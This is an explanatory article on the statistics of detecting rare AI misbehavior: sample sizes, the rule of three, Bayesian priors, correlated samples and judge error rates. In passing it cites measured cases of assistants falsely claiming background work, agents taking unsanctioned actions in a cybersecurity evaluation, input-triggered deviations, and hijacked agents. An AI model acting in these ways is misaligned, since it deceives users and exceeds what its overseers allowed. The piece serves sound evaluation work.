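# How many observations it takes to detect rare systematic deviations in AI behavior

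## Rare deviations, chance and what a sample can show

Developers and outside evaluators judge an AI system by examining a limited number of its outputs. This works for common faults, but a fault that occurs once in thousands or millions of uses may never appear in that sample. When something odd does appear, it may be an accident or a labeling mistake. If the terms are clear, we can calculate fairly exactly how many observations it takes to notice such a fault and to show that it isn't due to chance.

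A *deviation* is an output or action that departs from the system's expected behavior, under a stated definition. A *systematic deviation* is one that depends on something identifiable, such as an input, a context or a cause, rather than occurring at random. The *judge* is the person, written rule or other AI model that labels a transcript as deviating or not. *Ordinary sampling* means taking the system's inputs and outputs as they come and counting deviations, without seeking out cases likely to contain them.

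A chat assistant might deviate once in 10,000 uses, for example by claiming that work is going on in the background when none is. That rate, equal to 10 per 100,000, is realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI. For GPT-5.4, it found false claims of background work in 8.3 of every 100,000 assistant turns, compliance with requests about non-violent wrongdoing in 11.4, and disallowed depictions of violence in 13.7.

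The *deviation rate*, written p, is the probability that one observation, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, shows the deviation. Here p = 0.0001. An evaluator who tests the assistant on 1,000 uses has a probability of 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.905, of seeing no deviations. If the same assistant, unchanged, handles a million uses a day after release, it will produce about 100 deviations a day.

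### Counting rare events

If the uses are independent and each has the same deviation rate, the number of deviations X in n uses follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

When p is small and n is large, a simpler formula gives nearly the same numbers. This is the Poisson distribution, and it needs only the mean count, λ = np:

$$P(X = k) \approx \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

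For the test of 1,000 uses, the mean is 0.1. The formula gives probabilities of 0.905 for no deviations, 0.090 for exactly one, and 0.005 for two or more. The approximation is very accurate here. A theorem of the statistician Lucien Le Cam shows that the error, summed over all possible counts, is at most 2np², which is 0.00002. The theorem also covers uses with unequal probabilities, as long as the probabilities are small and the uses are independent. The mean is then the sum of the individual probabilities.

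A Poisson count has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its mean. If a system deviates once per 10,000 uses on average, a million uses a day give a mean of 100 deviations and a standard deviation of 10, so on most days the count lies between 80 and 120. A test of 10,000 uses has a mean of one deviation, but the chance of seeing none is e⁻¹, or 37%. That chance falls to 5% only at about 30,000 uses. The same calculation gives the rule that when n uses produce no deviations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

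Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the deviations come in bursts of 50 because one user repeatedly pastes the same troublesome text into the assistant. The mean is still 100 deviations a day, but they now come in an average of two bursts, and about 14% of days have none. An evaluator who sampled on such a day would find no deviations even in a very large sample, and the binomial formula would greatly overstate the evidence that deviations are rare.

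### Chance and labeling error

Suppose the judge is no longer perfect and wrongly flags 5 harmless transcripts in every 100,000. This is the *baseline rate*, the rate at which apparent deviations occur by chance or mislabeling when nothing systematic is present. Suppose also, generously, that it still catches every real deviation. In a test of 100,000 uses, a sound assistant then averages 5 flags, and the assistant that deviates once in 10,000 uses averages 15.

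An evaluator has to pick a cut-off. Suppose she decides beforehand to raise the alarm at 10 or more flags. A Poisson count with mean 5 reaches 10 with probability 0.032. This is the test's *false alarm rate*, the probability that it reports a systematic deviation when there is none. A count with mean 15 reaches 10 with probability 0.93. This is the test's *power*, the probability that it reports a systematic deviation of a given size when there is one. Power depends on that size, and would be much lower for a deviation half as common.

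With only 1,000 uses, the expected number of flags is 0.05 for the sound assistant and 0.15 for the deviating one. Even if a single flag is enough to raise the alarm, the power is only 14%, at a false alarm rate of 4.9%. No other cut-off would make the test useful, because the only lower one, zero flags, would raise the alarm every time.

Now suppose the larger test returns 12 flags. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. For 12 or more flags against a mean of 5, it is 0.0055. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that this calculation assumes chance alone was operating, so 0.55% is not the probability that chance produced the flags. They add that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it together, which in this example include the judge's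 error rate. If the judge actually mislabels 10 transcripts per 100,000 rather than 5, the p-value for the same 12 flags is 0.30, and the earlier 0.0055 resulted from underestimating the judge's error rate.

The judge's mistakes matter more as deviations get rarer, because the mistakes do not get rarer with them. If there are 10 real deviations per 100,000 turns, a judge that wrongly flags one turn in 10,000 doubles the count. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, and they describe their rates as outputs of a fixed measurement procedure that may be imperfect.

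Such counts raise three questions that require different evidence. The first is whether the deviation occurs at all. One confirmed transcript shows that it does, without any statistics, but a sample with no deviations needs interpretation. The second is whether the deviation occurs more often than chance or labeling error would produce. Answering this requires comparing the number of flags with a measured baseline, and a single transcript provides almost no evidence. The third is whether the deviation follows a pattern. Twelve flags where five were expected show an excess, if the baseline is right, but they don't show whether the flagged transcripts have anything in common. The transcripts might all contain the same tool call, come from the same week, or share nothing anyone can find.

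### One rate, two structures

Two assistants can have the same deviation rate for different reasons. A diffuse assistant has a 1-in-10,000 chance of deviating on each input, because of randomness in how the model generates its output. A triggered assistant always deviates on one input in 10,000 and never on the rest. Both deviate at a rate of 0.0001 averaged over all uses, but only the triggered assistant's deviation is systematic in the sense defined above, because it depends on the input.

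The quantity that separates them is the *elicitation probability*, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define as the probability that an output sampled from one fixed input shows the behavior in question. For the diffuse assistant it is 0.0001 on every input. For the triggered assistant it is 1 on a few inputs and 0 on the rest. The overall deviation rate is the average of the elicitation probabilities over the inputs that arrive:

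$$p = \sum_x D(x)\, e(x)$$

where D(x) is the share of uses with input x and e(x) is the elicitation probability of x.

A test that draws a fresh input for each observation cannot distinguish the two assistants, however large the test is. Each observation deviates with probability 0.0001 in either case, so the counts follow the same binomial distribution. An evaluator can detect the difference only by running the same input more than once. The table gives the probability that a test produces at least one deviation.

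| Test | Diffuse assistant | Triggered assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fresh inputs, one output each | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| One randomly chosen input, 30,000 outputs | 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 fresh inputs, 100 outputs each | 0.99995 | 0.095 |
| 100,000 fresh inputs, one output each | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |

Resampling a single input is enough to detect the diffuse assistant. It won't detect the triggered one unless the evaluator already knows the trigger, which can be found only by testing more varied inputs. The third row can mislead because its 100,000 observations test only 1,000 inputs for a trigger. Once a deviation has been found, ten reruns of the same input are enough to tell the two cases apart. The triggered assistant will deviate in all ten, while 999 times in 1,000 the diffuse one won't deviate in any.

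Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes the same split in terms of variance. The total variance of a model's score is the sum of prediction variance, which comes from different answers to the same question, and data variance, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the prediction variance. The diffuse assistant has only prediction variance, and the triggered assistant has only data variance. In the test with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs each, both produce 10 deviations on average, but the standard deviation of the count is about 3 for the diffuse assistant and about 32 for the triggered one, which usually gives no deviations and occasionally gives 100. Wang found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise when comparing two models on ordinary benchmarks. That finding shouldn't be assumed to hold for rare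 deviations, because with a trigger, all of the variance can come from the choice of inputs.

Real models fall somewhere between the two extremes, and repeated sampling shows that the diffuse component can be large. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around the safety training. With one output per request from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, 1.6% of requests produced a harmful output from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3% from Olmo-3-7B. With 10,000 random outputs per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful output rose to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

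The judge is also a language model, and it may flag harmless outputs as harmful. With 10,000 outputs per request, a false flag rate of only 1 in 10,000 would by itself give 63% of the requests at least one "harmful" output. If the judge erred equally often on every request and every model, its false flag rate could not be much above 2 in 100,000, because only 17.9% of the Olmo requests had a flag. Errors at that rate would account for about 18% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B, far short of 74%. Equal error rates are a strong assumption, though, and the individual percentages are probably less reliable than the general finding.

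The same experiments show that the elicitation probability can vary greatly between inputs. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without adversarial intent. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, they estimated a probability of about 1 in 7 million for the original wording and about 1 in 700 for the worst paraphrase. Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the gap somewhat, but plain sampling from the paraphrases with the highest estimates did produce harmful outputs sooner. Resampling one wording many times would have given a precise estimate for that wording but a poor picture of how the model responds to the underlying request.

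How the evaluator runs the model also determines which structure is visible. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so each input gives one fixed output and every elicitation probability is 0 or 1. All the rarity then lies in the inputs. This makes the mathematical problem clean, but the diffuse assistant would normally look flawless under such a test, because its deviations are among the less probable outputs that greedy decoding never produces.

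Whether the triggered assistant is worse than the diffuse one depends on the harm. Jones and colleagues distinguish two measures. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n queries, with one output each, produces the behavior. Over a million uses, it is practically 1 for both assistants. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose probability of eliciting the behavior exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one half, it is 1 in 10,000 for the triggered assistant and zero for the diffuse one. The two assistants are equally bad if a single occurrence is a catastrophe, but only the triggered one is dangerous if the concern is a user who can bring about the deviation at will.

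### Every rate belongs to a distribution of uses

The rate p depends on the mix of inputs, D, as well as the model's behavior, so it can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the trigger is a certain kind of refund request, which makes up one use in 10,000 overall but one in 100 at a retailer's help desk. The triggered assistant then deviates in 1% of uses at the help desk and never in a test set of programming questions. The diffuse assistant deviates at a rate of one in 10,000 overall, at the help desk and in the test set.

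Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the estimated probability of a rare behavior depends on the prompts used to measure it. They generated prompts from an artificial distribution, built with the help of a second language model, and estimated how often the tested model's output became extremely long or repetitive. Changing the second model changed the prompt distribution, and the estimates varied substantially as a result. They treat each probability as a property of the tested model and the prompt distribution together. They consider these probabilities useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but warn against using them to predict how often the behavior will occur in deployment.

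Rates measured on real traffic also depend on which conversations are sampled and when. The rates that Williams and colleagues report come from ChatGPT users who allow the use of their data, and exclude enterprise customers, API users, and conversations with file attachments. For many categories, the rates varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and its successor, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. If an evaluator measures 10 deviations per 100,000 in March and a different rate in April, the difference may come from a change in how people use the model rather than in the model itself.

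## What zero observed failures shows

Tests for rare deviations often find none. The usual margin of error doesn't help then, because it extends about two standard errors either side of the observed rate. When that rate is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, so the margin has no width. Medicine had this problem long before AI evaluation did. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed surgeons who reported no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of operations, and reminded them that a complication absent from the series can still happen. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) noted that clinical studies with no adverse events commonly left out the confidence interval.

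### The rule of three

An evaluator who has seen no deviations can still ask which deviation rates would make that result surprising. If each of n independent observations deviates with probability p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n, and it shrinks as p grows. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

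$$p \approx \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors in 1983 in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, under the title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| Observations with no deviation | Upper bound on the rate (95%) | As a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
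| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The approximation 3/n is very close to the exact solution. For 10,000 observations, the two values are 0.0003 and 0.00029953. Even at n = 30, which Eypasch and colleagues give as the lower limit for using the rule, they are 10% and 9.5%.

Other confidence levels and deviation counts change only the numerator of the bound. At 99% confidence with no observed deviations, the bound is 4.6/n, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. With one observed deviation, the 95% bound is 4.74/n, the rate at which the chance of seeing one or none falls to 5%. With two deviations, it is 6.30/n. To show with 95% confidence that deviations are rarer than 1 in 10,000, an evaluator therefore needs 30,000 observations if she sees none, about 47,400 if she sees one and about 63,000 if she sees two.

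### What the bound means

If the true failure rate were 3/n or higher, a test of n observations would have at most a 5% chance of finding no failures. The 95% confidence level refers only to this. Finding no failures therefore makes rates of 3/n or higher implausible, but does not show where below 3/n the true rate lies.

If the failure rate were exactly 3/n, a test of n observations would come back clean only about 5% of the time, so it is a mistake to read the bound as an estimate of the rate, as people sometimes do. A clean test happens 37% of the time at a rate of 1/n, 90% at a tenth of that rate, and 99% at a hundredth. The result fits all three rates reasonably well, although they differ by up to a factor of a hundred, so it is also a mistake to conclude that the rate must be close to zero.

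Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists' usual contrast agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the risk of the old agent. An agent exactly as risky as the old one would cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time, and an agent ten times as risky would still cause none 8% of the time. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show, at 95% confidence, that the new agent is no worse.

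### Priors when nothing has happened

To turn the bound into a probability statement about the rate itself, such as "there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n", the evaluator needs a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible rates that describes what she believed before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the test result to give a *posterior*, which describes what she should believe afterwards.

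A beta prior makes the calculation easy. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), where a and b set its shape. After n observations with no deviation, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a, b + n) posterior.

Setting a = b = 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n observations with no deviations, the rate then has a 95% posterior probability of being below about 3/(n + 1), which is nearly the same as the rule of three. The posterior mean, 1/(n + 2), is the probability that the next observation deviates, a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, is another common choice when one wants to assume little. It gives a 95% bound of about 1.92/n and a mean of about 0.5/n. After 10,000 clean transcripts, the bound is 0.03% with the uniform prior and 0.019% with the Jeffreys prior. Winkler and colleagues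 show that shrinking a and b together toward zero can bring the bound as close to zero as one likes, with the same data.

The choice between such priors would hardly matter if the sample contained a reasonable number of deviations. It matters here because of how (1 − p)^n, the probability of seeing no deviations, changes with the rate p. For rates well above 3/n, this probability is close to zero, so the test rules them out whatever the prior was. For rates well below 1/n, it is close to 1 and nearly flat, so the posterior keeps the shape of the prior in that range.

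Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that an assistant deviates once in 100,000 uses or once in 100 million. She reads 10,000 transcripts and finds no deviations. The probability of this result is 0.905 at the higher rate and 0.9999 at the lower one. Her confidence in the lower rate therefore rises only from 50% to about 52.5%, so the 10,000 transcripts barely help her tell the two rates apart.

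Winkler and colleagues recommend using a prior that reflects existing knowledge. The uniform prior assigns half its probability to rates above 50%, which nobody would believe about a contrast agent. They centered their prior on the old agent's risk of 0.15% and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 event-free patients, the 95% upper bound was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three value. When they varied the strength of the prior widely but kept its mean, the bound never exceeded 0.4%. The low bound therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one, so a reader who doubts that assumption has no reason to accept 0.11%.

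They also warn against treating the upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false positive rate at no more than about 0.023%. With that rate and a prevalence of 1 in 250,000, the probability that she had the disorder is below 2%. With a Bayesian posterior mean of 1 in 14,000 as the false positive rate instead, it is about 5%. Using the upper bound overstated the test's error rate and so understated the probability that she was ill.

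### Independence and effective sample size

The rule of three and its Bayesian counterparts use the formula (1 − p)^n, which holds only if the observations are independent. In AI evaluations they often aren't, because running one prompt many times takes less work than writing many prompts.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts 100 times each and sees no deviations in the 10,000 transcripts. If the assistant has the same small chance of deviating on every prompt, she has 10,000 independent observations and the bound is 0.03%. If each prompt either always or never produces the deviation, she has only 100 independent observations and the bound is 3%.

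Most systems lie in between. Suppose some share of prompts can trigger the deviation, each with the same elicitation probability e, and the rest never do. A prompt that can trigger the deviation will do so at least once in 100 runs with probability 1 − (1 − e)^100. From this we can calculate the *effective sample size*, the number of fully independent observations that would give the same bound.

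| Elicitation probability of a susceptible prompt | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the deviation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 6,340 | 0.047% |
| 0.001 | 9,520 | 0.032% |

The evaluator doesn't know which row applies, since she has seen no deviations. Unless she has other evidence, she can safely claim only the 3%. She could have avoided the problem by drawing 10,000 different prompts and running each once, which gives 0.03% in every row. The prompts would have to be separate draws from the distribution of uses, because a thousand prompts that differ only in the names and dates filled into one template may behave like a single prompt.

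The same question of what to count arises when a test finds failures. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation of seven models in which the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is about 16 actions per 100 runs, and 8% of runs had at least one such action. One model took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). Another model took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

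Runs are a better unit to count than actions, because one action in a run makes further ones likely. AISI says that the 19 cases were not separate incidents. Even the runs were not fully independent, since agents in later runs found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The binomial formula assumes independence, so it would overstate how much is known about any of these percentages.

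The five remaining models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. That puts an upper bound of 6.6% on their average rate, but someone deploying one of these models needs the bound for that model. If the runs were split evenly, each model had about nine, which gives an upper bound of 28% per model.

### The other premises

A clean test bounds the deviation rate only on the distribution of inputs it sampled. If the test leaves out a language that makes up 1% of real use, and the assistant always deviates in that language, 30,000 clean transcripts give a bound of 0.01% even though the rate after release is 1%. More data from the same test would not reveal this. If the mismatch is limited, so that no input is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the rate in use can be at most five times the rate in the test, and the bound rises from 3/n to 15/n.

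The evaluator also has to fix the sample size, or at least the stopping rule, in advance. Suppose a team must show 3,000 clean transcripts before release, and its assistant deviates once in 1,000 uses. The assistant has a 5% chance of passing. Each time it fails, the team changes the system prompt, which happens to have no effect, and starts again from zero. After 14 attempts, the team has a better than even chance of having passed, and it will eventually pass if it keeps trying. A reader who sees only the final 3,000 transcripts can't tell that earlier attempts failed.

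A subtler version of this error involves no discarded data. The evaluator plans to stop at 3,000 transcripts if they are clean, to continue to 4,744 if she has seen one deviation, and to continue to 6,296 if she has seen two. Each of these numbers is correct for a test planned at that size from the start. But at a true rate of 1 in 1,000, having three chances to pass raises the probability that she wrongly declares the rate to be lower from 5% to 9.4%. Stopping at a planned number of clean transcripts doesn't raise this probability as long as any deviation ends the attempt permanently.

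Finally, the bound assumes that the system stays the same. Suppose three successive versions of an assistant each produce 10,000 clean transcripts. Pooling them gives a bound of 0.01%, but only on the average rate across the three versions. The deviations could all come from the current version, whose own bound is still 0.03%. A new system prompt or tool can change the rate as much as retraining can. These bounds also assume that the judge notices every deviation. If it misses half of them, the bounds double.

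### Driverless cars

The best-known use of this arithmetic outside medicine concerns driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as one observation, they calculated

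$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1 - 0.0000000109)} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. For outcomes that happen more often, the requirement is far smaller. Showing an injury rate no higher than the human one would take 3.9 million miles without an injury.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths by test driving alone.

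Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when they wrote. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of it, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, it would have passed 275 million miles, the distance that once looked out of reach, about a week into July. But those miles came from carrying paying passengers rather than from testing before release.

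Reaching 275 million miles is enough only if nobody has died. According to a Tucson news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. If this death counts, the multiplier is 4.74 instead of 3, the upper bound for 271.3 million miles is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, and lowering the bound to 1.09 would take 435 million miles. If it doesn't count, the bound for 271.3 million miles is 1.10.

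The death belongs in the Waymo count, even though the car seems to have done nothing wrong, because the human figure of 1.09 includes every road death regardless of fault. A fair comparison that excluded blameless cases from the Waymo count would also have to exclude them from the human figure, which would lower the human rate and raise the number of miles required.

The human benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022, which would cut the requirement to 224 million miles without a death. Neither figure matches Waymo's conditions very well, because the national rate covers all roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, while Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas. Waymo also changed its software while collecting those miles.

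Waymo's record is much more informative about more frequent outcomes. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark, which it adjusts for the areas where its cars drive. The published numbers imply about 3 such crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. The comparison is Waymo's own, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of that size. The result supports a claim about serious crashes overall, but doesn't necessarily hold for deaths, which are a small part of that total.

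### Conservative Bayesian inference

RAND's calculation uses only the miles driven, but engineers usually know more about a car before it goes on the road. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) propose a way to use this knowledge without overstating it. They object to ordinary priors because choosing a complete distribution forces people to assume things they don't know, and with few or no failures those assumptions can determine the result.

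Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, requires much less information. The assessor states a demanding engineering goal ε and a confidence θ that the system has met it. She also gives a lower limit on the failure rate, since no real car can be perfect. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least favorable answer to the question at hand.

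For a record with no failures, this worst case is simple. With probability θ the failure rate is exactly ε, the worst value that still meets the goal. With probability 1 − θ it is just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The number of failure-free observations needed for 95% posterior confidence is then approximately

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 19 + \ln\left(\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{p - \varepsilon}$$

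where 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with a goal one hundred times stricter. They found that 69 million miles are enough for someone with 90% prior confidence, while someone with 10% needs 476 million. The table adds the value for 50%, and the same calculation for an assistant that should deviate less than once in 10,000 uses and has a goal of once in a million.

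| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Miles without a death | Transcripts without a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 52,000 |
| 50% | 273 million | 30,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |
| No prior (rule of three) | 275 million | 30,000 |

The reduction in testing at 90% is large, but it comes entirely from the prior. At 95% the formula requires no testing, because the assessor already has the confidence she wanted. The argument about safety is then about the grounds for θ rather than the number of miles.

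Even with unlimited failure-free testing, the method can't support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor never said that a lower rate was likely. A single failure also greatly increases the testing needed. After one death, claiming fewer than 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles takes 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method and 90% prior confidence. Under the worst-case prior, a car that met its goal would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car missed its goal.

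Zhao and colleagues also work out what happens when the system changes, which matters for AI models that developers update often. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim at 90% prior confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, she needs no more miles. If she is 99% sure, the new version has to drive about 19 million miles. If she is 80% sure, it has to drive about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the calculation includes no engineering evidence for the new version and relies on a doubtful comparison with the old one.

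The prior evidence therefore has to support the claim that the failure rate is below ε, where ε is well below the rate that testing is meant to establish. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar past systems that, after similar checks, turned out to be free of safety faults over long operation, then lowering it somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. Their main hope is a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They don't expect much help from proofs about the car's machine-learning parts.

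Some deviations of an AI assistant allow a similar argument. If the assistant might send money without approval, a short program outside the model can block every transfer that lacks a signature, and engineers can check that program thoroughly. No equally simple barrier can stop the assistant from falsely claiming that it is working in the background. 10,000 clean transcripts from earlier tests can't show that the rate of such claims is below one in a million. Without a record of how similar models behaved over many millions of uses, 90% confidence that the rate is that low would be little more than a guess.

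## Telling a raised rate from a background of false alarms

Some deviations settle the matter the first time they appear. If an assistant sends money that nobody approved, and the transfer shows up in the bank's records, the evaluator has no need to compare it with anything. She only has to observe enough uses for the deviation to turn up. In n independent uses, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which reaches 80% at

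$$n \approx \frac{\ln 5}{p} \approx \frac{1.61}{p}$$

At a rate of 2 in 10,000, she needs about 8,000 uses.

An evaluator needs far more observations if flags can also appear for reasons other than the deviation. Suppose a sound assistant already produces 1 flag per 10,000 uses, and she wants to know whether a new version produces 2. A single flag is almost no evidence that the rate has doubled.

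### Sample sizes with a baseline

If she knows the baseline exactly, she can use the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook. For a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, it is

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}\,s_0 + z_{1-\beta}\,s_1)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where p₀ is the baseline, p₁ is the raised rate, s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of a single observation at those two rates, α is the false alarm rate and 1 − β is the power. The z values come from the normal distribution. They are 1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate and 0.842 for 80% power. With p₀ = 0.0001 and p₁ = 0.0002, the formula gives about 80,000 uses, ten times as many as before.

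In 80,000 uses, the sound assistant averages 8 flags, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and the other averages 16, with a standard deviation of 4. A cut-off between 12 and 13 lies 1.645 standard deviations above the lower mean and 0.842 below the higher one. With fewer uses, the two distributions overlap too much for any cut-off to meet both requirements.

The normal approximation slightly underestimates the number of uses needed when counts are this small. A cut-off of 13 flags gives a false alarm rate of 6.4%, and a cut-off of 14 gives a power of only 73%. NIST describes a correction that adds 1/(p₁ − p₀) to the number of uses, which is 10,000 here. An exact Poisson calculation gives a similar total of about 91,000 uses, with a cut-off of 15.

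Usually the evaluator doesn't know the baseline and has to measure it, for example by running the old version on an equal number of uses. Both counts then vary by chance, and the number of uses per version becomes

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

This is about 185,000 per version, or 370,000 in all. The table gives the results of the three formulas for other rates.

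| Rate to detect, per 10,000 | No baseline | Known baseline of 1 per 10,000 | Measured baseline, uses per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,400 | 24,000 | 62,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 80,000 | 185,000 |
| 1.5 | 11,000 | 286,000 | 618,000 |
| 1.1 | 15,000 | 6.4 million | 13 million |

The first column changes little from top to bottom because any deviation counts. In the other two columns, only the excess over the baseline counts, and the required sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of that excess. An increase of a tenth over the baseline is therefore practically impossible to detect, even though an evaluator who could trust every flag would see a deviation within 15,000 uses.

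Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, did this calculation for eight public test sets. To show that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1%, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model. The largest of the eight sets has 2,100, and their power to detect such a change ranges from 15% to 59%. The 1% rate is an assumption, not a measurement of any model. Although all eight sets are much too small for this comparison, seven are large enough to rule out a rate of 1% for a single model, which takes only 299 prompts if none of them produces harmful output.

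These numbers are minimums because they assume independent observations and only 80% power. By Kaur's correction, a test set with ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template needs almost twice as many observations. With 80% power, there is also a one in five chance of missing a real increase. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which is about measuring how much a model helps people do harm, argues for at least 95% power, on the grounds that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. In the example, 95% power would take about 158,000 uses with a known baseline and about 325,000 per version with a measured one.

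### How the judge creates a baseline

Labeling errors alone can create a baseline of false alarms. Two numbers describe these errors. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the judge flags a transcript that contains a deviation, and *specificity* is the probability that it passes one that doesn't. The *false positive rate* is one minus the specificity.

When deviations are rare, even an accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms. If an assistant deviates once in 10,000 uses, a million transcripts contain about 100 deviations. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags about 90 of them, along with about 1,000 clean transcripts, so only 8% of its flags are real. The false positive rate is ten times the deviation rate. An evaluator who knows the false positive rate exactly needs about 790,000 transcripts to detect the deviation by counting flags. If she has to measure that rate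 on transcripts known to be clean, she needs about 1.6 million clean transcripts and another 1.6 million from the assistant being tested.

Real detectors are often much worse than this one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen non-attack 88% of the time. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it produced 12 false alerts for each true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, one alert in 250 would be true. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 as a checker of fabricated citations. If 2% of citations were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 flags would be false.

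For rare deviations, false positives distort the count much more than missed cases do. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, drawing on their work at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content. A judge that misses 10% of violations lowers the measured rate by a tenth, however rare violations are, but a false positive rate of 0.1% roughly doubles a true rate of 0.1%. They therefore tune their prompts to minimize false positives, as long as sensitivity stays acceptable.

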